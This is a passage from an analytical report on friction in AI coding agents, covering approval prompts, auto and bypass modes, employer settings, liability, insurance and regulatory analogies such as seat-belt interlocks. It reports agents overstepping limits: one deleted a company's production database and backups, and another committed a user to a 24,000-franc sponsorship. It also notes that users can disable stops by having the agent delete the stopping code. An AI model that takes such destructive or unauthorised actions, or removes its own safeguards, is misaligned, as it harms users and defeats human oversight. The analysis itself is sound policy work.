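After that, users installing such an app see only a warning with an "Install Anyway" button. The delay is meant to counter scams in which a criminal stays on the phone and talks the victim through the security warnings. Restarting the phone ends the call and cuts off any remote access, and the day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone for advice. Neither step requires the victim to understand a technical warning.

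Google's *Frequently asked questions* states that users complete the process once per account and that the permission carries over to a new phone. The wait doesn't apply to apps installed from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool. Employers can also distribute unregistered apps through their own store to phones they manage.

The advanced flow launched in August 2026. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, the registration rules took effect on 30 September for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and will expand worldwide in 2027. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) says the expansion will start in January and, over several months, extend the rules from seven app distributors to every source of apps.

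Simons's *Take a look* (2026) reports that users who saw screenshots of the process were frustrated, and that a readers' poll earlier in the year found widespread opposition. These were readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, who are more likely than most people to want unregistered apps. They can't easily avoid the rule by buying another Android phone. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate by F-Droid, which distributes open-source apps, that more than 95% of Android devices outside China are certified and therefore covered by the rule. An iPhone isn't much of an alternative either, because Apple generally restricts outside apps even more.

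Few people will ever face the one-day delay, since Google says registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs. Those who do need to wait only once, so they have little to gain by leaving Android afterward. A user who hates daily prompts has more reason to leave, because the prompts keep coming.

Even so, Google relaxed its plan. In September 2025 it was telling developers that phones would block unregistered apps. It added the advanced flow after hearing from experienced users who wanted to take the risk. It also let students and hobbyists share an app on up to 50 devices without an identity check, up from 20. A company may respond to complaints even when its customers can't easily leave.

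Google can impose harmful delays as well as useful ones. In *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation*, F-Droid's team points out that the flow is part of Google Play Services, not the operating system. Google could therefore restrict or remove it without users' consent. Google also runs the largest Android app store, so it may profit when apps from elsewhere are harder to install.

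It's too early to tell whether the delay prevents scams. Forsythe cites an estimate that consumers worldwide lost $442 billion to scams in a year, but this covers all scams, including those that never involve an app. The reasoning behind the delay is plausible, but a criminal might still persuade some victims to call back the next day.

An agent vendor could copy Google by making users wait before they change a setting instead of before each action. For example, users might have to wait a day before turning on bypass mode, which would stop them from doing it in a moment of irritation. Claude Code users currently only have to accept a warning the first time. But the vendor would have much less hold over its customers than Google does, since most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already used more than one agent. The delay also wouldn't protect someone who waited the day and then left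 bypass mode on for years.

### Tightening settings that users have loosened

Vendors can also suspend permissions that users have already given. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, disables users' broadest allow-rules. Anthropic doesn't change the settings file, so those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic's change tightens permissions substantially, because many users had written very broad rules. Vista's tightening was more trouble for users because they had to answer the new prompts themselves, whereas in auto mode a model does most of the extra checking. Anthropic's change therefore shows that a vendor can take back permissions without interrupting people much. It is weaker evidence that users would accept losing the same permissions if they had to approve each command again.

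Anthropic asks users for some effort when an action would send code or passwords outside their environment. The automatic reviewer is designed never to approve this, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Leaving auto mode takes a keypress, so the rule only slows users down, unless an employer has removed the other modes.

### What an employer can fix

Managed settings are settings that an organisation's administrator fixes and its employees can't change. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, they override anything an employee or project sets in Claude Code, except in a few security-sensitive cases where an employee's stricter setting still applies.

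An administrator can choose which mode new sessions start in, and can disable bypass mode, auto mode or both. Anthropic also provides a setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules written by employees. Without it, engineers at a company that forbids bypass mode could still allow every Python command, which has nearly the same effect. Administrators can install these settings as a file on each machine. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that they can also send them from a web console.

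Codex has a similar system. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company controls its own engineers' agents. Requirements that users can't override keep Codex inside its sandbox. The agent can reach websites that OpenAI expects it to need, but must get approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI blocks some sites outright, including Pastebin, where anyone can post text publicly. Commands that only read pull requests run without approval, while OpenAI can block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them.

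OpenAI also keeps logs of what users asked for, what the agent did and which actions got approval. When security software on a computer raises an alert, another AI system reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI says it aims to let everyday low-risk actions through without friction and to stop riskier ones for review, although the reviewer is often a model.

These controls can force a prompt to appear, but they can't make anyone read it. An employer that disables bypass mode and auto mode makes its engineers answer every prompt themselves. Judging by Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, such a policy might do little more than record who approved each command. A sandbox or a ban on a command works the same whether the engineer is alert or exhausted, so managed settings are more useful for enforcing those safeguards than for making engineers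 pay attention.

### What employers want from that control

An employer usually bears more of the loss from an accident than the employee who caused it. In the invented example, three stops a day left a user who bore 30% of the loss slightly worse off. The same stops would leave an employer that bore 80% $360 a year better off, even after paying wages for the time they take. But a hundred prompts a day would leave that employer $1,400 worse off. On these figures, the employer should require the three stops and remove the hundred prompts.

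The example leaves out that the employer also wants the agent's output. If an overnight job like Nuro's stops for approval soon after it starts, the company loses a night's work, however quickly someone answers the prompt in the morning. An employer that relies on such jobs could reasonably reject even a well-chosen stop, or have the agent set aside the risky step and continue with other work.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it kept the mode opt-in for customers on the enterprise plan and those who reached Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to switch these customers over within about a month, but on 22 October it was still promising enterprise administrators an email before their default changed. The exception lasted about three months.

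Administrators can still choose manual approval for their whole organisation, but they now have to act to get it, and inertia affects them too. However, an administrator needs to make the change only once for it to apply to every employee. Anthropic doesn't say how many have done so.

The companies in Anthropic's customer stories used their control mostly to remove prompts. Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Vorwerck reports that managing permissions had previously meant keeping lists of approved commands by hand, and that Claude Code still rejected commands when people combined them. Garner's platform engineering manager said the company's monitoring and fairly standard workflows gave it much more confidence in letting agents run.

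Gusto adopted auto mode partly to stop prompts from pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. It also routes its agents' connections to other software through a gateway that limits what the agents can do. Like Garner, it replaced much of the friction with safeguards that work in the background.

Some employees chose to keep friction. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who approves each action by hand when working on production infrastructure, said he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. An engineer who expects to answer for an accident feels the loss more than the money alone would suggest, and may slow down without a company rule.

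These companies don't show what a typical employer does, because Anthropic's promotional post was unlikely to include one that had reviewed auto mode and kept manual approval.

### How much friction employees will accept

An employer can control only the tools it manages. OpenAI ties its engineers' Codex logins to the company's workspace, which keeps their work under company rules. A similar restriction at another company wouldn't stop someone from running a different agent on a personal laptop, and people will be more tempted to do that if the approved agent is stricter.

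*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) explains why employees go around security rules. The researchers interviewed 17 people at two large companies about why they did or didn't comply. The employees weighed the effort a rule required against the benefit to themselves and their employer. They would put up with some inconvenience for the company's sake, but once that tolerance was used up, they became much less likely to comply. The researchers argue that companies should manage this tolerance as carefully as they manage money.

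On this account, an approval prompt competes with every other security task in the working day. Suppose a developer will tolerate five minutes of security tasks a day, and passwords, login codes and access requests already take three. Three agent stops at 40 seconds each would use the remaining two minutes. A hundred prompts at six seconds each would take ten minutes, and the developer would look for a way to avoid them.

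Employers can block two ways around the prompts by forbidding bypass mode and ignoring employees' own rules. But the easiest way is to approve everything without reading, which takes no technical skill and looks like compliance in the company's records. An employer that blocks the others without reducing the number of prompts may push people towards this one. The prompts would then give no protection but still cause much of the interruption.

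The more promising approach is to remove routine prompts first, with a sandbox or an automatic reviewer, and save users' attention for a few decisions that need a person. The study's 17 interviews can show how people reason, but not how many such decisions a developer would tolerate. They also suggest that the length of an interruption isn't all that matters, because people put up with more when they can see the point. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical or production code. A 40-second stop there may bother them less than a six-second request to run the tests.

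## Could liability make friction worth its cost?

People who would have to pay for the damage an agent does have a reason to prevent it if they can. In the invented example, three stops a day cost $440 a year and prevented an expected loss of $1,000. They were worth keeping only for someone who bore at least 44% of that loss, and the user bore 30%.

Liability law could raise someone's share of accident costs above the 44% threshold, but this helps only if the stops catch enough accidents. If they caught 76% of accidents, the threshold would rise to 58%, and if they caught as few as Anthropic's testers did, no share would be high enough.

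### Who should pay, in theory

American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand to decide whether someone was negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

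In the invented example, P × L is 5% of $20,000, or $1,000. That is more than the three stops cost, so a careful person would use them. A hundred prompts cost $2,200, so nobody would be negligent for leaving them out. Selective friction therefore passes the test and constant prompts fail it, at least with these figures. The formula also includes everyone's losses, whereas the user counted only their own. However, a real court wouldn't know the exact chance of an accident. A sandbox could also lower that chance enough for the three stops to fail the test too.

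In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. A court then has to identify that party, but it can leave them to work out which precautions are worth taking, since they bear the loss.

With agents, it can be hard to tell who could most easily have prevented the harm. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running an Anthropic model, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. PocketOS could have kept a copy elsewhere, Cursor could have held the call for approval, and Railway could have waited a day before erasing anything. Railway's delay might well have been the least burdensome precaution, because it would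 also have protected customers from their own mistakes without interrupting them.

The economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making an injurer pay. Under a negligence rule, a vendor that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, while under strict liability it pays for those too. Both rules encourage worthwhile precautions, but strict liability also makes the vendor consider the remaining accidents when it decides how widely to sell the agent. However, users who expect compensation under strict liability have less reason to be careful, so the law often reduces the payment to victims who were careless.

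Liability can preserve the three stops without making the user pay. If the vendor had to cover the $700 a year that falls on other people, supplying the agent without stops would cost it $700 more per user. If it passed that on, a user who dropped the stops would be $560 a year worse off instead of $140 better off. But the vendor would first look for something cheaper than stops, such as a better automatic reviewer.

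### What the law covers

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers.

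A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, which for an agent might include approving prompts without reading them. The directive's preamble adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor can't escape this liability by contract, although a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

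But many victims of coding accidents won't be able to claim compensation under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. A vendor could be liable if its agent erased someone's family photos, but a company that lost its production database couldn't claim under the directive. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money an agent spends by mistake. The directive will matter more as vendors sell agents with automatic review to consumers.

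California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. A vendor can therefore still point out that the user approved the action. With the autonomy defence gone, records of that approval may become more valuable.

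Contracts also limit what customers can recover from vendors. Claude Code's warning about bypass mode already assigns responsibility to the user. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at twelve months of fees. For a developer paying $100 a month, the cap would be $1,200, or 6% of the $20,000 loss in the example. With a 5% yearly chance of an accident, the vendor would expect to pay that developer $60 a year, which is unlikely to outweigh customers' complaints about interruptions.

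Such a contract doesn't bind a colleague or stranger whose data the agent destroys. They could sue for negligence or over a defective product, but American courts often reject those claims when the loss is purely financial.

### What courts have decided

The most prominent ruling on agents so far concerns hacking law. Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that used Amazon customers' accounts, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking statutes. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the judges' view, the user had accessed Amazon's computers, not Perplexity.

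Other courts could apply this reasoning and treat an agent that causes damage as its user's tool, which would leave users with more of the loss. But they don't have to, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the ruling depended on how this particular agent worked and doesn't protect vendors from contract or tort claims (civil claims for harm).

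Companies have had less success disowning their own AI. According to Goryachev, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) welcomes this kind of outcome and says a company that won't stand by its agents' statements doesn't deserve customers. Vendors may be liable too. PYMNTS describes a case in which a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of applicant-screening software, on the theory that its tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

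None of these rulings settles whether approving an agent's action shifts the blame to the user. The nearest precedent may be *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned lawyers for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had signed the brief and kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. But lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, and usually the time to do so. A court might expect less of a developer answering the hundredth approval prompt of the day.

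### A record of consent

If approval does shift blame to the user, a vendor can protect itself by asking more often. Each extra prompt costs the vendor almost nothing and creates a record that the user agreed. That record may be just as useful in court even if the user never read the prompt. Liability could therefore bring back the hundred prompts a day.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and its maker.

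After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but found no basis for charging Uber. The driver had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but federal investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency among its safety drivers.

Legal theory doesn't fully prevent this. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that tort law usually assigns responsibility for AI according to how much control the user had and how much the maker could foresee. Approval prompts formally give users a lot of control, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) doubts that users would have it in practice, because they can't realistically review each of the hundreds of decisions that agents make across a network.

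Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts use an agent's log to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a general request like his shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment, and that a vendor could be liable for letting an agent make one without a spending cap or a confirmation.

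Yao's proposed standard would require an agent to describe any irreversible, costly or legally significant action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. Yao says courts could apply this standard without expertise in machine learning, since they would only need to check whether the vendor had built in specific safeguards. But it is much easier to establish that a prompt appeared than that a tired person could have made good use of it. A court that checked only whether the prompt appeared would encourage record-keeping that protects only vendors.

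The log could also help the user. If it showed that the user had approved fifty harmless requests and answered the dangerous one in half a second, a lawyer could argue that the approval meant little. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a vendor whose logs were missing or selective. The outcome would depend on whether the court considered only the user's agreement or also whether the vendor had given them a fair chance to refuse.

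### Bypass mode and what vendors know

Turning on bypass mode is stronger evidence of consent than approving the fiftieth prompt, because the user has to change a setting deliberately and accept a warning. Yao thinks an informed, specific choice, proportionate to the risk, could increase the user's share of the fault. But it wouldn't excuse everything that followed. For example, someone who lets an agent send replies unsupervised hasn't agreed to let it publish false accusations about other people.

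A user could also argue that the vendor pushed them into using bypass mode. So many people use it that the vendor can easily foresee its use. If the only practical alternative was answering a hundred prompts a day, a court might reasonably ask why the vendor hadn't offered something better. This argument is weaker now that Anthropic has released auto mode.

Anthropic will struggle to argue that an approval prompt was an adequate safeguard after publishing evidence of how rarely people refuse dangerous commands. In product liability cases, American courts generally prefer a feasible safer design to a warning, and an automatic reviewer that caught far more of the same commands looks like a feasible safer design. Rivals that still rely on prompts may have the same problem, since Anthropic's results are public.

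PYMNTS reports a law firm's warning that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards are settled. For agents, automatic review could become the standard, which would give vendors little reason to add friction. But following the rest of the industry isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same logic, vendors could all be negligent if they all dropped an effective stop that imposed little burden.

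Holding vendors responsible for what they know also gives them a reason not to run experiments like Anthropic's or not to publish the results. Strict liability avoids much of this problem, since the vendor pays for the accident regardless of what it knew.

### When British banks had to pay

Since October 2024, Britain has usually made banks and other payment firms bear the loss from authorised push payment fraud, even though the victim approved the payment. In this kind of fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Before the rule, reimbursement was mostly voluntary. Firms that had signed an industry code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most others refunded far less.

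Since October 2024, firms have had to reimburse eligible fraud victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. The rule left firms to choose how to prevent fraud.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compares the rule's first year with 2023.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Fraud losses | Down about 21%, or £73m a year |
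| Share of losses reimbursed | Up from 54% to 65% |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | £44m to £56m a year |
| Net benefit | £17m to £29m a year |
| Net benefit with late-reported and international scams included | Between −£4m and £8m a year |

The last row assumes that scams reported late fell as much as the others, and that the rule caused the entire £39m rise in scams that send money abroad, even though it doesn't cover them. Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

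Firms most often reported adding safeguards that customers don't see, such as better monitoring of transactions. In Frontier Economics' interviews, they also described more warnings, questions and delayed payments, mainly for riskier customers and transactions. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". This is close to selective friction, and the firms adopted it because they would otherwise have to pay for more fraud.

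The friction put some people off. One payment provider reported that the share of customers completing a purchase fell by about ten percentage points after a firm began requiring a card reader for first payments to a merchant. But there was no sign that people were making fewer bank transfers overall, and the number sent through the main system grew by 12% in the rule's first year.

The evaluation can't prove that the rule reduced fraud, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. But the pattern across firms is encouraging. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms with unusually high rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but one of them told the evaluators that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in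 its new controls.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims are slow to notice, such as romance and investment fraud. Frontier Economics counted only losses reported within six months, to compare the two periods fairly, and acknowledges that it can't yet judge these scams.

The evaluation found no evidence that reimbursement made customers careless, an effect that risk compensation would predict. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, so users might behave differently if an agent's vendor advertised that it would pay for any damage.

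The regulator had also published figures on how much fraud each large bank suffered and how much it reimbursed. Firms used these mainly to compare themselves with one another, and there was no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. Paying for losses changed the banks' behaviour much more than publishing them did, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that safety ratings will solve the lemons problem for agents.

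The British rule keeps a limited defence for firms, which can refuse to reimburse a customer who wasn't cautious enough, such as one who ignored a relevant warning. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value on this ground, although one rejected over a quarter. If the defence had been easier to use, banks might have relied on showing warnings instead of stopping fraud. A liability rule for agents would need similar limits on how far a user's approval protects the vendor.

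Such a rule would also be harder to administer. A fraudulent payment has an exact value and a regulated firm at each end. If an agent deleted a database, someone would have to work out what the data was worth and whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or the user gave bad ones. Users could move to a free AI agent whose developers have no money to pay damages, much as some fraud seems to have moved to payments the British rule doesn't cover.

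### What insurers will pay for

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. Suppose an employer is responsible for the whole $20,000 loss, but its insurer pays everything above the first $5,000. The employer bears 25% of the loss, so the three stops, which cost it $440, would save it only $250. The insurer would save the other $750, so it could offer a discount of, say, $300 for using the stops, and both would be better off.

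Insurers have so far put more effort into excluding AI losses. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes clauses, dated January 2026, that insurers can add to businesses' general liability policies. One removes cover for injuries and property damage linked to generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction of rapid adoption, but a Verisk executive who helped write the clauses didn't know how many insurers were using them.

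These clauses may not change much for coding agents, because the standard general liability policy already doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property. Policies for cyber incidents and professional errors are more relevant. The law firm Fenwick notes that such policies could cover some AI losses without mentioning AI, but that insurers are now adding explicit AI terms, which exclude losses more often than they cover them.

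An exclusion puts the loss back on the company using the agent. The employer in the example would again bear all of it and would want the three stops. It might also decide to keep agents off its production systems.

A policy that paid only if a person had approved the agent's action would reward friction more directly, but there is little evidence that insurers sell one. *The Underwriters Already Voted*, from the newsletter autonomousintelligence, reports that insurers now commonly ask businesses at renewal whether they use AI and how they oversee it. CoverVector, an insurance website, says that insurers offering conditional cover want "human-in-the-loop safeguards". Asking about oversight is a much weaker incentive than refusing a claim because nobody approved the action.

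A company could also meet a strict approval condition with prompts that nobody reads. An insurer would learn more from planted test prompts, and could charge less to companies whose staff caught most of them.

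## Could regulation require friction that buyers dislike?

Liability and insurance put a price on accidents and let vendors decide how to respond. A regulator can instead require every vendor to build in the same friction. In the invented example, three stops a day produced a net gain of $560 a year across everyone affected but left the user $140 worse off. If only one vendor added the stops, it could expect to lose customers to vendors that didn't. A rule binding all vendors would remove that disadvantage.

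Governments have imposed unpopular friction on whole industries before. A US rule that prevented cars from starting until people fastened their seat belts lasted about fourteen months. Europe's requirement that banks verify customers' identities when they pay online has survived. European websites also have to ask visitors about cookies, and the EU is still debating how to remove those banners.

### What a common rule changes

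If every agent must make the same three stops, a user who dislikes them gains nothing by switching to another agent. Few people would give up agents altogether to avoid a $140 loss, because an agent that saves ten minutes a day is worth $2,200 a year at the example's wage of $60 an hour. Vendors also have less reason to resist the requirement if it applies to their rivals too. Holding all vendors to the same requirement is the usual solution to the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe.

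But the rule ends only the competition between vendors. A user who can disable the stops would still save $140 a year, which is well worth a few minutes of effort. For example, the command-line version of Codex is open source, so a user could easily delete the code that makes it stop, or ask the agent to delete it.

Users could also move to products outside the regulator's reach. A regulator can fine a company that sells in its country, but it has little power over a volunteer project or a foreign firm with no office there. If enough users moved, the rule would mainly burden the vendors that obeyed it.

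Users annoyed by a rule are also voters, and they can get it repealed. Vendors can also obey a rule in form only. If the law requires an approval prompt but doesn't require it to be effective, the vendor whose prompt is quickest to dismiss has an advantage.

A common rule can also make everyone repeat the same mistake. If a government had required approval prompts for all agent actions in 2025, Anthropic couldn't have replaced most of those prompts with a reviewer that caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than its paid testers did.

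### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, most Americans didn't wear seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, preferred air bags and other devices that protect people without their having to do anything. From January 1972 it let carmakers fit a warning light and buzzer instead. Drivers kept these from going off by knotting the belt or buckling it behind the seat.

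When it became clear that air bags would be late, NHTSA required a stronger device, the ignition interlock, in all 1974-model cars from 15 August 1973. The engine would start only if the driver and any front passenger sat down and then fastened their belts or pulled them out more than four inches.

Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reviews what happened. One study observed drivers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas.

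| Cars | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972 models without a reminder | 23% |
| 1972 models with light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973 models with light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974 models with interlock | 59% |

NHTSA's own count in 19 cities showed a similar jump in belt use, from 28% to 67%. Belt use barely differed between the 1972 and 1973 models, so any extra care among people with newer cars can't explain much of the increase.

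The interlock therefore worked much better than the buzzer, but four in ten drivers of cars that shouldn't have started without a belt weren't wearing one. Some owners disconnected the interlock. Others could buy the Belt-Mate, a gadget that overrode it. An advertisement in NHTSA correspondence listed the Belt-Mate at $4.98, with the complaint that drivers had to buckle up a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat before the car would start.

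In a February 1974 letter, NHTSA said that dealers couldn't disconnect an interlock as part of a sale. It also supported a bill to stop repair shops from doing so, but the bill exempted owners, who had the strongest reason to disconnect it. NHTSA had some warning that owners might do this. In a rental-car trial it had paid for, a third of drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

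Congress received many complaints, and in October 1974 it banned NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer. President Ford said in his signing statement that the interlock had a laudable goal but was "intensely unpopular" and an unacceptable intrusion by the government.

Much of the gain then disappeared. A later survey reported by Automotive Fleet found that 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore seat belts, compared with 21.1% for 1976 models, which never had an interlock. The surveys may have used different counting methods, but the Transportation Research Board also reports that belt use fell as more owners disabled the interlock.

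NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test on rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% without it. The requirement was still in force almost thirty years later. An ineffective rule like this can last longer than an effective one because hardly anyone minds it enough to complain.

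The Transportation Research Board blames the interlock's failure partly on haste. NHTSA had done little testing, the public wasn't ready, and drivers had to wear a belt even to idle the engine or creep along at low speed. Two later policies succeeded. States passed belt laws and fined people who broke them, and by the time of the Board's review 75% of Americans wore belts. Carmakers also fitted air bags, which the public had wanted all along. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over measures that forced them to buckle up. Users who prefer an automatic reviewer to approval prompts make much the same choice.

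### Strong customer authentication

Since September 2019, European law has required banks and other payment firms to verify a payer's identity in two of three ways: by something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). Regulators gave firms until the end of 2020 to comply for online card payments. For an online purchase, the bank's app typically shows the shop and the amount, and the payer approves with a fingerprint. The approval is valid only for that amount and that recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

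The rule seems to reduce the fraud it was meant to prevent. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank report that strong authentication remains effective against the types of fraud that were common when the law was passed, especially with cards (EBA, 2025). An earlier edition of their report, summarised by The Paypers, found lower fraud rates on authenticated payments than on others. Firms can skip the check for payments they consider low-risk, so authenticated payments would be expected to be riskier, which makes their lower fraud rate more convincing evidence that the check works.

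Criminals have adapted to the rule. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. According to A&O Shearman, a law firm, fraudulent credit transfers grew by 24% and card fraud by 4%. The EBA points to a rise in scams that manipulate the payer. Authentication does little to stop these scams, because the victim is the account holder and passes every check.

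Some fraud also occurs where the rule doesn't apply. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that card fraud is 17 times higher for some cross-border payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. Payments abroad are riskier for other reasons too, so the missing check probably explains only part of the difference.

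The effect on abandoned purchases is less certain. Regulators collect fraud figures from payment firms, but estimates of abandonment come mainly from merchants and companies that sell smoother checkouts, and both have an interest in high numbers. One payment provider in Frontier Economics' evaluation lost purchases to a card-reader requirement, so an awkward check can put customers off, but one case doesn't show how often this typically happens.

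Even a small loss of customers would matter to shops. Card fraud was 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023. If the check drove away 1% of sales, the lost sales would be worth about 32 times the remaining fraud. This exaggerates the harm, since a shop loses only its profit on a missed sale, the customer may buy elsewhere, and there would be more fraud without the check. But it shows why a rule that applied to every payment would have been hard to defend.

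The exemptions made the rule less burdensome. A firm can skip the check on online payments of up to €30, until the payer has made five in a row or spent €100. It can also skip the check for repeated payments of the same amount and for recipients the payer has listed as trusted. It can skip the check on larger online card payments if it analyses the risk of each one, up to a limit that depends on how much fraud it has had.

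| Firm's fraud rate on online card payments | Largest payment it can exempt |
|---|---|
| At most 0.13% | €100 |
| At most 0.06% | €250 |
| At most 0.01% | €500 |

A firm that prevents fraud in the background can therefore spare its customers some friction, but loses that freedom if fraud rises. The exemptions reward firms for results, whereas the interlock rule rewarded carmakers only for installing a device. However, A&O Shearman notes that the number of fraudulent card payments suggests criminals may be exploiting the exemptions.

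### Cookie consent banners

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to track them for advertising. EU law has required consent for most non-essential cookies since a 2009 amendment, and the General Data Protection Regulation tightened the definition of consent in 2018. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* sets out the rules as they apply in Austria. Cookies that keep a shopping basket or a login working need no consent, so a site that uses only these needs no banner. For other cookies, a site must ask first, can't tick the box in advance, and must make refusing as easy as accepting.

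The rule is written to spare low-risk cases and reward sites that don't track anyone, but many sites depend on advertising and would rather show a banner than stop tracking visitors. They design the banner themselves and earn more when visitors accept.

GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform* cites research from the privacy group noyb suggesting that only 3% to 10% of users actively want tracking, while banner design pushes consent rates as high as 90%. Noyb campaigns on this issue, and 90% is the top of the range. Many people may be indifferent to tracking without wanting it. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that clicking "accept" is often poor evidence of what someone wants.

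In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people state their cookie choices once, through an automatic signal that websites would have to respect. People could also refuse with one click, and a site couldn't ask again for six months (Euronews, 2026). Critics told Euronews that the system could create new gatekeepers and make online advertising more expensive for European businesses. According to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*, the proposal resembles a plan from nearly a decade earlier that the Commission discarded.

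The member states rejected the automatic signal on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), their negotiating position removes the signal but keeps one-click refusal, after which a site must wait four months before asking again. It also adds situations in which sites don't need consent, such as measuring audiences and keeping devices secure. None of this is law yet. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported a week later that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, after which Parliament, the member states and the Commission have to agree on a text.

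noyb blames lobbying by Google and some member states for the loss of the signal. In September, 19 privacy groups, consumer groups, businesses and academics had asked legislators to keep it, according to MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026). If noyb is right, a company that the banners were meant to restrain has been defending them. This isn't as odd as it sounds, because a banner that most people accept is better for an advertising business than a signal that lets them refuse everywhere at once. An agent vendor could come to like compulsory approval prompts for a similar reason, if courts treat a click as consent.

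### Why the payment rule fared better

| | Interlock | Payment authentication | Cookie banners |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people meet it | Every time they start the car | Some payments and logins | Most new websites, then again after a while |
| How visible the benefit is | Only in a crash | Fairly, since people know about stolen cards | Hardly at all |
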